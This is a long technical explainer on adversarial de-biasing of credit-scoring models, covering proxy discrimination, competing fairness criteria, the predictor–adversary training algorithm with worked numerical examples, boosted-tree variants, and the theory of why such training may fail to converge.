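# Adversarial de-biasing of credit models

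## Why can a credit model discriminate without seeing race, gender or age?

Adversarial de-biasing trains a credit model so that its scores reveal as little as possible about a borrower's race, sex, age or other protected attributes, which are characteristics that lenders cannot legally discriminate on. The method trains two models together. A predictor estimates whether the borrower will repay, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute from the predictor's output. Training penalises the predictor when the adversary predicts it correctly.

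A credit model that never receives a protected attribute can still produce scores that depend on it, because the remaining inputs correlate with it. Leaving the attribute out of the data is simpler than adversarial de-biasing, and lenders in the United States often have to do so. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, generally forbids lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants for their race, religion, national origin or sex, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022).

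### From application to decision

A lender builds a credit model from records of past loans. Each record pairs the facts known at application, such as income, existing debts and payment history, with whether the borrower later defaulted. Definitions of default vary. In the US credit-score data that Hardt, Price and Srebro analysed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), default meant falling 90 days or more behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. For a new application, the model uses the inputs to estimate the probability of default. The score, S, is one minus that probability, so a higher score means a lower estimated risk of default. Commercial scores such as FICO use a different scale, from 300 to 850.

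A credit model contains weights, numbers that set how much each input moves the score. Training searches for weights that reduce the loss, a single number for how wrong the scores are on past loans. A common loss adds, for each loan, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A borrower with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss by repaying and 2.30 by defaulting. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the loss stops falling. This procedure ignores why an input lowers the loss, so if an applicant's district helps to predict repayment, it gets weight whether it reflects local job losses or only who lives there.

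The lender sets a cutoff and approves applications that score above it. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even when four borrowers repay for each one who defaults, so the cutoff should be a 0.80 probability of repayment. Hardt and colleagues used a FICO score of 620, a common US cutoff for prime-rate loans, which corresponded to an 18 percent rate of default on any account. Since a lender can move the cutoff, analysts often evaluate the score itself by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

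### What deletion leaves behind

Take 200 invented past borrowers, 100 in Group A and 100 in Group B, living in two districts.

| | North | South | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76 of 80 repaid (95%) | 18 of 20 repaid (90%) | 94 of 100 repaid |
| Group B | 15 of 20 repaid (75%) | 56 of 80 repaid (70%) | 71 of 100 repaid |
| Both groups | 91 of 100 repaid | 74 of 100 repaid | 165 of 200 repaid |

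Within either group, northerners repay slightly more often than southerners, by 5 percentage points. Suppose the lender deletes the group column and trains on district alone. The model can then learn only from the bottom row, so it gives every northern applicant a score of 0.91 and every southern applicant 0.74, a gap of 17 points. Five of those points reflect the difference between districts within each group. The other 12 arise because most of Group A lives in the North and most of Group B in the South. District has become a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute.

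If new applicants resemble the old borrowers, a lender using a cutoff of 0.80 approves everyone in the North and rejects everyone in the South, so it approves 80 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B. If the model had access to the group, the lender would have approved all of Group A and none of Group B. Deleting the group narrows that gap, but it also causes the lender to reject Southerners in Group A, who repay 90 percent of the time.

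District alone identifies the group of 80 percent of these borrowers. Real credit files hold many more inputs, which together can identify the group more accurately. With three clues as accurate as district, independent of one another within each group, a majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time, and with five about 94 percent. Hardt and colleagues call such clues redundant encodings. They point out that when the other inputs fully reveal race, a race-blind rule becomes the same as the profit-maximising rule that uses race openly.

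The influence an attribute keeps after it is removed varies with the data and the model. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) removed gender from a database of retail borrowers. Most of the models they then trained passed their statistical tests of fairness, but some highly non-linear models still failed, probably because such models can pick up combinations of inputs that reveal the group even where each input alone is a weak predictor of it. A model that passes may also still be unfair, since a test can miss a real difference in a limited sample.

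Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on US mortgage applications and withheld the protected attributes from all of them. They then tested whether prediction errors had the same distribution in each protected group, and all four models failed the test. The data record whether the lender denied the application, not whether the borrower later defaulted, so some of the disparity may come from lenders' past decisions rather than differences in risk.

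### Three definitions of fairness

Whether the lender in the example treats Group B unfairly depends on which borrowers we compare. Z is the protected attribute, Y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if they default, and t is the cutoff.

Demographic parity holds when the score or decision is statistically independent of the protected attribute. For decisions, this means equal approval rates, or P(S > t | Z = A) = P(S > t | Z = B). The district model fails this test because it approves 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. Its approval ratio, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the reference group, is 0.25. Analysts often treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning, a convention that Hurlin and colleagues trace to US hiring guidelines from 1978.

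The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores who repays. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would approve 94 people in Group A and 71 in Group B, and would fail the parity test. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) also warn that if one group defaults more often and the lender equalises approvals anyway, more of that group's members end up with debts they cannot pay, which can hurt them more than rejection.

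Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal approval rates across groups among borrowers with the same true outcome: P(S > t | Y = y, Z = A) = P(S > t | Y = y, Z = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0. The lender with perfect foresight meets this requirement, but the district model does not. Among people who would repay, a lender using it approves 81 percent of Group A (76 of 94) and 21 percent of Group B (15 of 71). Among people who would default, the figures are 67 and 17 percent. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates only among those who would repay.

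Calibration within groups requires that borrowers with the same score default at the same rate in every group. The strict form also requires the score to equal the true repayment rate, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z = z) = s for each group z. The district model also fails this test, because a score of 0.91 corresponds to 95 percent repayment in Group A and 75 percent in Group B.

Two other models on the same data show how the criteria differ. One uses both group and district, and the other assigns everyone the overall repayment rate, 0.825.

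| | Group and district | District only | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, A / B | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% | 100% / 100% |
| Approved among repayers, A / B | 100% / 0% | 81% / 21% | 100% / 100% |
| Approved among defaulters, A / B | 100% / 0% | 67% / 17% | 100% / 100% |
| Calibrated within groups | Yes | No | No |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Of the three models, the most accurate is the only calibrated one, but it does worst on demographic parity and equalized odds. The model that satisfies both of those criteria cannot distinguish between borrowers.

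This is an instance of a general result. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can have the same average among repayers in both groups, and the same average among defaulters in both groups, only if the groups repay at equal rates or prediction is perfect. The core of the argument is short. Let p be a group's repayment rate, r the average score of its repayers and d the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its repayment rate, so

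p·r + (1 − p)·d = p.

Equalized odds, applied to the whole score, forces r and d to be the same in both groups. The equation then allows only one value of p, so the two repayment rates must match unless prediction is perfect (r = 1 and d = 0). Even with perfect prediction, demographic parity conflicts with calibration unless the repayment rates match, because it makes the two average scores equal, and under calibration those averages are the repayment rates. Meeting the criteria only approximately does not remove the conflict, since Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version for that case.

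A lender therefore has to choose, and the choice costs money. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 credit scores from 2003. With one cutoff for everyone, Black people who would not default qualified for loans much less often than their white or Asian counterparts. That single cutoff earned 99.3 percent of the maximum profit. Separate cutoffs for each group earned 92.8 percent under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues could only move cutoffs on a finished score, so retraining the model might lose less profit.

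These criteria are also limited in what they can diagnose. Hardt and colleagues constructed two artificial populations. In one, the best score uses group membership directly as a predictor. In the other, repayment depends only on a feature whose distribution differs across the groups. Many people would call the first score discriminatory but hesitate to say the same of the second. Yet score, outcome and group have the same joint distribution in both populations, so no test based on those quantities alone can tell the populations apart, and neither can an adversary that works from the score and the true outcome.

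### Before, during and after training

Kozodoi and colleagues sort fixes by when they intervene. Those applied before training alter the data. One of these, reweighing, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if repayment were unrelated to group. In the example, this raises the weight of Group B's repayers and Group A's defaulters, and the retrained district model gives scores of 0.85 in the North and 0.80 in the South. The gap is back to 5 points, but no decision changes, because the southern score is 0.799 before rounding and the cutoff is 0.80. Atif and Giudici point out that most group criteria assess a model together with its cutoff, so a model can look more or less fair when only the cutoff moves.

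Fixes applied after training, such as the separate cutoffs of Hardt and colleagues, leave the model unchanged and adjust its output. For equalized odds, their method needs two cutoffs per group and a random draw for applicants who fall between them. Such fixes work on any score, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when deciding and apply a different standard because of it. That raises the problem of disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute or a close proxy for it. Disparate impact is an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, such as the use of district in the example. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact on July 21, 2026, and opponents are contesting the change in court.

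Adversarial de-biasing is one of the methods that act during training. These methods can in principle give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, because training optimizes for both at once. They also require full access to the data and the training process, and Kozodoi and colleagues warn that replacing a lender's existing model may require a regulator's approval. In their catalogue, adversarial de-biasing is one of only two methods that can target equalized odds for several protected attributes at once, which matters to lenders because US law forbids discrimination on nine grounds. The lender needs the protected attribute in the training records so that the adversary can learn to predict it, but the finished predictor scores new applications without it.

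## How are the predictor and the adversary trained against each other?

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the adversary's predictions from the predictor's current scores. The second adjusts the predictor to make those predictions worse while keeping the scores accurate.

### Origins

Researchers used adversaries for other purposes before applying them to fairness. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the idea to 1991, when Schmidhuber used it to learn representations whose parts were independent of one another. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to generate realistic data by training one network to produce examples and a second to tell them from real ones.

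Edwards and Storkey wanted to turn each person's record into a list of numbers, called a representation, that was useful for prediction but did not reveal a protected attribute. One network produced the representation, a second reconstructed the record from it, a third predicted the outcome, and a fourth, the adversary, predicted the attribute. Without the reconstruction and outcome prediction, the first network could hide the attribute by giving everyone the same representation. On census records (predicting income, with gender protected) and hospital records (predicting readmission, with race protected), the method mostly achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than an earlier method based on clustering people.

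Their inspiration was *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to train a model on one kind of data, such as labelled film reviews, and use it on another, such as book reviews. The network's early layers feed two branches, one that predicts the label and one that predicts which dataset an example came from. The early layers should make the second branch fail, which means raising its loss, but standard training software only minimises losses.

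Ganin and colleagues solved this with a gradient reversal layer, which they placed between the early layers and the second branch. The layer passes data forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients passing back through it by −1. If the second branch's loss has a slope of 0.5 with respect to a weight in the early layers, ordinary training would lower that weight. The reversal changes the slope to −0.5, so the same training rule raises the weight. The second branch's own weights still train normally because they lie beyond the reversal layer. An earlier version, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), multiplied the gradient by −λ, where λ sets the strength of the reversed signal.

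In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) applied gradient reversal to fairness and asked which records the adversary should train on. The task was again to predict income from census data, with gender as the protected attribute. In theory, an adversary that trains on people with both outcomes pushes the model towards demographic parity, and one that trains only on people with the favourable outcome pushes it towards equal opportunity. The experimental results broadly matched the theory. Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness more than training it on a random sample, and made repeated runs more consistent, but reduced accuracy more. Even 500 records, 1.5 percent of the training data, had a significant effect in most cases. This is encouraging for lenders who know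 the protected attribute of only a few borrowers, although the study tested only one attribute in one dataset.

### The 2018 algorithm

The standard version of adversarial de-biasing comes from Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018). They connected the adversary directly to the predictor's output and changed how the predictor updates its weights. The fairness criterion determines what the adversary receives.

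| Criterion | The adversary's inputs | Records it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | All |
| Equalized odds | Score and true outcome | All |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Only borrowers who repaid |

For equalized odds, the adversary receives the true outcome, which already helps it predict group. In the two-district example, a borrower who repaid has a 57 percent chance of being in Group A, and a borrower who defaulted has a 17 percent chance. The adversary can learn these probabilities whatever the predictor does. The score improves its predictions only if it adds information about group beyond what the outcome provides, and equalized odds forbids that extra information.

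The adversary receives the score rather than the decision to approve or reject. The decision changes only at the cutoff, where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to work out how to adjust the weights.

The predictor's loss, L_P, measures its errors in predicting repayment, and the adversary's loss, L_A, measures its errors in predicting the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues do not prescribe formulas for these losses. *Adversarial Mitigation*, the user guide to their method in the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, gives logarithmic loss for categories, such as race, and squared error for continuous quantities, such as age in years.

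In the two-district example, the best an adversary can do without the scores is give everyone a 50 percent probability of belonging to Group A, for an average logarithmic loss of 0.69. With the district model's scores, it can give northerners 80 percent and southerners 20 percent, which lowers its loss to 0.50. The predictor is trained to raise the adversary's loss back towards 0.69 without losing too much accuracy.

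Let W be the predictor's weights and U the adversary's. In each round, the training program takes a batch of past loans, computes the scores and the adversary's predictions, and works out three gradients. The gradient of L_A with respect to U tells it how to improve the adversary, and it moves U a small step against that gradient. The other two both concern the predictor's weights:

- g, the gradient of L_P with respect to W
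- h, the gradient of L_A with respect to W

The program then moves W a small step against

g − proj_h g − α·h.

The middle term is the projection of g on h, the part of g that points along the same line as h. Its formula is (g·h / h·h) h, where g·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. Subtracting it leaves the part of g that does not affect the adversary's loss, at least for a small step. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and the penalty α controls the size of that term.

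### A worked update

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.2. The projection of g onto h is (3, 0). Subtracting it from g leaves (0, 1), and then subtracting 0.2·h gives (−0.2, 1). The table compares this result with two simpler rules. Multiplying the last two columns by the step size gives the approximate change in each loss.

| Rule | Direction | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
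|---|---|---|---|
| g alone | (3, 1) | −10 | −3 |
| g − α·h | (2.8, 1) | −9.4 | −2.8 |
| g − proj_h g − α·h | (−0.2, 1) | −0.4 | +0.2 |

With the penalty alone, the step improves the predictor quickly but also lowers the adversary's loss, so group is easier to predict from the new scores than from the old ones. The full rule raises the adversary's loss and still improves the predictor, though far more slowly. Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty as well as the projection because, without the penalty, random variation between batches would tend to let information about group back into the scores.

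The full rule has two drawbacks. It can make the predictor worse, since any α above one third would raise L_P with these gradients. It can also discard useful progress. If g were (−3, 1) instead, the two gradients would conflict, and a plain step against g would lower the predictor's loss by 10 and raise the adversary's by 3, both of which are desirable. But the projection removes the first component of g regardless of its sign, so the direction is still (−0.2, 1), and the step lowers the predictor's loss by only 1.6 and raises the adversary's by only 0.2.

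These calculations hold for small steps that follow the computed direction exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained both models with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, so a step can still lower the adversary's loss. AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, also departs slightly from the formula by computing a separate projection for each block of weights, which removes more of g than a single projection would.

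### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, the same census dataset that Beutel and colleagues used. The predictor was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, here that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They treated sex as the protected attribute and aimed for equalized odds.

The adversary was also small. It first passed the score through an adjustable function that could push values above 0.5 towards 1 and values below 0.5 towards 0, so it could use the final classification as well as the score. It then weighted the result differently for people with high and low true incomes.

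De-biasing reduced accuracy on the 16,281-person test set from 86.0 to 84.5 percent. A false positive is a person the model wrongly classifies as earning more than $50,000, and a false negative is a person earning more than that whom it fails to identify.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
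| False positives | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| High earners correctly identified | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |

The method worked by the measure that Zhang and colleagues chose. The gap between the sexes in false positive rates fell from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates fell from 8.2 to 1.1. Neither remaining gap was statistically significant.

The rates converged even though the de-biased model correctly identified only two more high-earning women. Women's false positives rose from 120 to 313, and the model missed 222 more high-earning men. On net, it made 249 more errors, 191 of them about women. If these had been loan decisions, the model would have approved 193 more women who went on to default and only two more who would have repaid, and it would have rejected 222 more men who would have repaid. Equalized odds permits this because it does not require either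 group's error rates to improve.

The experiment also differs from lending in that Zhang and colleagues let the predictor use sex and race, which lenders normally have to leave out. A predictor that is given a person's sex can use it to offset other inputs that correlate with sex, while a predictor without it can only change the weights on those inputs.

### Design choices

Zhang and colleagues attached the adversary to the score, whereas Beutel and colleagues attached it to an inner layer. The network computes the score from that layer, so if the layer contains no information about the protected attribute, neither does the score. Removing the information from the layer is a stricter condition, because the score can be free of it even when the layer is not, and Beutel and colleagues note that this may reduce accuracy. An inner layer makes more sense when other models will reuse it. For example,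 a lender might share one representation between models for approval, pricing and credit limits. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues studied reuse where one party prepares the representation and others use it for purposes it does not know. They matched a different adversarial objective to each fairness criterion and found that this choice was crucial to fair predictions.

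Zhang and colleagues suggested that a very simple adversary is enough when the outcome and the protected attribute are both categories, however complex the predictor is. Fairlearn's examples follow that advice, with 3 hidden units in the adversary and 50 in the predictor. Other evidence favours larger adversaries. An adversary with a single logistic unit can only learn whether a group becomes more or less common as the score rises. If Group B clustered in the middle of the range and Group A at both ends, it might find no pattern even though the scores revealed a great deal about group membership. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may recover bias that remains after training against a weak one.

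Zhang and colleagues wanted equalized odds, but their first settings often produced models closer to demographic parity. Raising the penalty weight, α, during training helped. They set α to the square root of the step number, t, and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t to keep training stable. By step 100, α is 10 and the step size is a hundredth of its initial value, so their product has fallen to a tenth. The toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn keep α fixed by default, at 0.1 and 1 respectively, though AIF360 offers the square-root rule as an option.

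Edwards and Storkey explain that the other networks get only a weak gradient if the adversary is too good and an uninformative one if it is too poor. Results sometimes improved when they paused the adversary's updates while its accuracy was above about 90 percent, and paused the other networks' updates while that accuracy was below about 60 percent. Developers can also pretrain the predictor without any penalty, then pretrain the adversary on the resulting biased scores, so that the adversary's gradients are already informative when the two models start training against each other.

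AIF360 accepts several protected attributes and treats each combination of their values as a separate group, so two sexes, five racial categories and two age bands make 20 groups. This lets the adversary detect a pattern that affects only older Black women, for example, but the rarest combinations may have very few records to learn from. Most research still handles one attribute at a time.

These choices interact, and training is often unstable. Fairlearn's guide warns of mode collapse, in which the predictor learns to give everyone nearly the same answer. In the guide's first example, which uses the Adult data and little tuning, the model has the opposite problem. It predicts the lower income bracket for 98 percent of women but only 48 percent of men.

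A second example raises the penalty over time and checks the model every 50 steps. Training is set to stop when the gap between the sexes is under 3 percentage points, accuracy is above 80 percent and neither bracket makes up more than 99 percent of predictions. In the guide, the final gap is 13 points, in the opposite direction from the first example. In Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, the same settings give a gap of 3 points. Accuracy is 80 to 81 percent in both, only 4 or 5 points more than a model would get by putting everyone in the lower bracket. A lender would need to repeat the training several times and examine each result before trusting any of them.

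### Boosted trees

The 2018 method requires a predictor that learns by gradually changing its weights, as a neural network does. Many lenders use boosted trees, which are often more accurate on tabular data such as credit files. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions about their inputs and gives each resulting group a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from many small trees. The training program builds the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It never changes a tree after adding it, so the adversary's gradient has no weights to adjust.

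Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) found a way around this in *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*. Ordinary boosting already uses a gradient, but takes the slope of the loss with respect to each borrower's current prediction. This gives each borrower a residual, r, which is the direction and amount their prediction should move. With the logarithmic loss, the residual is the actual outcome minus the score, so a borrower who repaid and was scored 0.70 has a residual of 0.30. The next tree learns to predict these residuals from the inputs.

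Grari and colleagues add a neural network as the adversary and compute a second residual, t, for each borrower. It says how the prediction would have to move to make the adversary more accurate. The next tree then learns to predict

u = r − λ·t,

where λ is the penalty. Once the new tree is in the model, the adversary updates its weights on the new scores, and the process repeats.

Suppose two borrowers, one from each group, both repaid and both have a score of 0.70. The adversary has learned that high scores suggest Group A, and it gives both a 60 percent probability of belonging to that group. A higher score would make its prediction more accurate for the Group A borrower and less accurate for the Group B borrower. If t is 0.10 for the Group A borrower and −0.15 for the Group B borrower, and λ = 1, their targets are 0.20 and 0.45, although their scores and outcomes are identical. If the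 tree cannot use group as an input, it can fit this difference only through inputs that correlate with group. Where its splits isolate a set of borrowers who mostly belong to Group B, the average target is higher, and so are the new scores.

This method omits the projection used by Zhang and colleagues. Grari and colleagues found that the projection did not improve results for demographic parity, and that a similar method without it did about as well. One possible reason is that a large enough penalty makes the projection redundant. In the worked update above, any α greater than 3 would raise the adversary's loss without a projection, and the square-root schedule passes that value after nine steps.

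If the predictor's trees learned too quickly, they produced biased scores early on that the adversary could not correct later. Grari and colleagues therefore pretrained the adversary on the scores of a biased model and updated it several times for each new tree.

One of the four tests used the records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, 22 percent of whom defaulted, with gender as the protected attribute. The fairness measure was the lower of the two predicted default rates, for men and for women, divided by the higher. Ordinary boosted trees had a ratio of 0.77 and an accuracy of 82.9 percent, while adversarial training raised the ratio to 0.90 and lowered accuracy to 82.2 percent. At the same ratio, accuracy was 81.5 percent with a single logistic unit as the adversary and 81.4 percent with the neural-network method of Zhang and colleagues. Boosted trees trained against the larger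 adversary were more accurate in all four datasets.

The differences are small, partly because a model that never predicted default would already be right 78 percent of the time. The ratio of predicted defaults also makes the initial disparity look larger than the ratio of approvals would. If a model predicted default for 10 percent of one sex and 13 percent of the other, the ratio of predicted defaults would be 0.77, but the approval ratio would be 0.97.

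Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, built a similar system from XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, with a logistic regression as the adversary. They explain that the adversary should not also be a boosted-tree model because its input, the score, changes every round, and trees fitted to old scores stay in the model. A logistic regression or a neural network can revise all of its weights.

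On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, with age as the protected attribute, Eberhard and colleagues' adversarial model raised the approval ratio from 0.82 to 1.00, while accuracy fell only from 70.6 to 69.8 percent. This may be a case of mode collapse, because 700 of the borrowers are good risks, so approving everyone would give an accuracy of 70 percent and an approval ratio of exactly 1. Eberhard and colleagues also propose leaving the original model unchanged and training a separate model to adjust its scores.

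Boosted trees can also be de-biased without an adversary, which removes the need to keep two models in balance. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) penalises the Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' score distributions, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In its experiments, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the alternatives.

### Pseudocode

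The outline below follows the 2018 method, with optional pretraining. The constants a and b set the initial step sizes. With boosted trees, the update of W is replaced by a new tree that predicts r − λ·t.

```
train W to minimise L_P                    # optional pretraining
train U to minimise L_A on the scores      # optional pretraining

for t = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    take a batch of past loans (X, Y, Z)
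    S = predictor(X, W)

    if the goal is demographic parity:  V = S
    if the goal is equalized odds:      V = (S, Y)
    Z_guess = adversary(V, U)

    g = gradient of L_P(S, Y) with respect to W
    h = gradient of L_A(Z_guess, Z) with respect to W
    k = gradient of L_A(Z_guess, Z) with respect to U

    p = (g·h / h·h) h                      # 0 if h = 0
    α = sqrt(t)
    W = W − (a / t) (g − p − α h)
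    U = U − b k

    stop if accuracy and fairness on separate data are acceptable

keep the predictor, discard the adversary
```

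## What does the zero-sum argument guarantee, and what can it miss?

In theory, training against the best possible adversary penalises the predictor in exact proportion to the information its scores carry about the protected attribute. In practice, the adversary may be weaker than this, and training may never converge. Either problem can leave the scores with bias that the adversary fails to detect.

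### The game behind the training

Leaving the projection aside for now, training tries to solve

min over W, max over U of L_P(W) − λ·L_A(W, U),

where W and U are the weights of the predictor and the adversary, L_P and L_A are their losses, and λ is the penalty. The predictor's weights should make the expression as small as possible. The adversary's weights should make it as large as possible, which means making L_A small.

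In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The predictor and the adversary can play such a game by sharing one objective, which the predictor minimises and the adversary maximises. This objective includes L_P because the predictor has to be accurate as well. The adversary does not, but L_P does not depend on U, so adding it to the adversary's objective changes the adversary's result by the same amount for every choice of U and leaves the best U the same.

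To find the best adversary, hold the predictor fixed. Let p(z | s) be the true share of group z among borrowers with score s, and q(z | s) the probability that the adversary gives. With logarithmic loss, the adversary's average loss is

L_A = H(Z | S) + the average of KL(p, q) over all borrowers.

The conditional entropy, H(Z | S), is the uncertainty about a borrower's group that remains after seeing the score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q), measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The best adversary therefore gives the true shares, and its loss is H(Z | S). Putting that loss into the objective gives

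L_P(W) − λ·H(Z | S) = L_P(W) + λ·I(S; Z) − λ·H(Z).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about group before seeing the score, and the mutual information, I(S; Z), is how much the score reduces that uncertainty. Since H(Z) depends only on group sizes, the predictor in effect minimises L_P + λ·I(S; Z). Mutual information is zero only when score and group are independent, which is demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, Y, the mutual information term becomes I(S; Z | Y), which is zero only under equalized odds.

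Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, derived this result for particle physics, where a classifier should not depend on uncertain experimental conditions. With λ = 1, the objective has a lower bound of H(Y | X) − H(Z), where X stands for the inputs. A model that reaches this bound is independent of Z and as accurate as the inputs allow. In lending, models usually cannot reach it, because inputs that predict repayment also correlate with group. The value of λ then determines the trade-off between accuracy and independence.

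In the two-district example, the district model's scores of 0.91 and 0.74 give L_P = 0.438 and a mutual information of 0.193. Giving everyone a score of 0.825 raises L_P to 0.464 and reduces the mutual information to zero. The uniform score is better once 0.193λ exceeds the 0.026 increase in L_P, so for any λ above about 0.13 the game's solution gives every borrower the same score.

A compromise between the two is never the best choice. Scores of 0.83 and 0.82 would identify the district, and therefore the likely group, just as well as 0.91 and 0.74. Mutual information measures how well the scores separate the groups, regardless of how far apart the scores are. A real adversary's output usually changes gradually with the score, so it penalises a small gap less than the theory predicts.

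### Three propositions and their assumptions

Zhang and colleagues proved three propositions about their own version of the method. Proposition 1 says that, when training ends, the adversary gains nothing from the score. It assumes that L_A is convex in U (it curves upwards, like a bowl) and concave in W (it curves downwards, like a dome). It also assumes that some weights W₀ give every borrower the same score, that some weights U₀ ignore the score and are the best response to W₀, and that training converges, to W* and U*. The proof is a chain:

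L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀).

The first inequality holds because the adversary cannot lower its loss by switching from U* to U₀, the second because the predictor cannot raise the adversary's loss by switching from W* to W₀, and the third because U₀ is the best response to constant scores. The final equality holds because an adversary that ignores the score has the same loss whatever the predictor does. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

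Proposition 2 concerns demographic parity. It assumes that Z is categorical, that the adversary sees only the score S and has reached the lowest possible loss, and that this loss equals H(Z). The score must then be independent of Z, since any dependence would make H(Z | S) smaller than H(Z), and the best adversary would have achieved that smaller loss. The same argument proves Proposition 3 for equalized odds, where the adversary also sees the true outcome Y and its loss is H(Z | Y).

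| Assumption | Proposition | Does it hold for neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| L_A is convex in U and concave in W | 1 | Generally not |
| Some weights give everyone the same score | 1 | Yes |
| The adversary can ignore the score without losing anything else | 1 | Depends on its design |
| Training converges | 1 | No guarantee |
| The adversary reaches the lowest possible loss | 2 and 3 | No guarantee |
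| That loss is H(Z), or H(Z \| Y) | 2 and 3 | At best approximately |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind Proposition 1 fail in most uses of neural networks. Concavity fails even in the simpler case where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the adversary is a logistic regression on that score, because L_A is then convex in the predictor's weights. The adversary in their census experiment also breaks the assumption about U₀. It multiplies the true outcome by the score, so it cannot use the outcome without also using the score.

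Propositions 2 and 3 need no assumption about curvature, so they apply to any kind of model. However, they guarantee little more than that a model has no detectable bias if the best possible adversary finds none. It is difficult to show that a particular adversary is the best possible one.

A restricted adversary gives a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that fooling a linear regression only rules out a linear relationship between the score and Z. Squared error, which Fairlearn uses for continuous attributes such as age, also weakens the guarantee, because it trains the adversary to predict only the average age at each score. Suppose everyone with a score of 0.6 is 45, while half of those with a score of 0.8 are 25 and half are 65. The average age is 45 at both scores, so knowing the score doesn't improve the adversary's prediction, even though it reveals who is 45.

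The projection in the 2018 update rule also means that the rule is not gradient descent on the game above. At a solution of the game, the gradients for accuracy and fairness balance, so g = λh, where g and h are the gradients of L_P and L_A with respect to W. For example, if h = (1, 0), g = (0.2, 0) and λ = 0.2, gradient descent on the game would stop because g − λh = 0. The projection removes all of g, which leaves −0.2h, so the next step under the 2018 rule raises the adversary's loss further. The rule therefore moves past the trade-off set by λ and continues towards independence, regardless of how much accuracy is lost.

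### Why training may never settle

A game can have a solution that gradient steps never reach. In the simplest example, the predictor has one weight, w, and the adversary has one weight, u. The predictor minimises w·u and the adversary maximises it. Here w can represent how strongly high scores favour Group A, and u how strongly the adversary associates high scores with Group A. The solution is w = u = 0, where the score contains no information about group and the adversary does not use it.

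If both models update at once with step size η, the rule is

w → w − η·u and u → u + η·w.

With a step size of η = 0.1, weights that start at w = 1 and u = 0 move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). Each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1, so the weights spiral outwards. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) explains that this happens at any fixed positive step size. If the step size shrinks as 1/t, the distance levels off at 1.9 times its starting value but never falls.

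In a credit model, the score favours Group A until the adversary learns the pattern. The predictor then overcorrects until the score favours Group B, and the adversary reverses its predictions. This kind of cycle may be why Fairlearn's two examples ended with gaps between the sexes in opposite directions.

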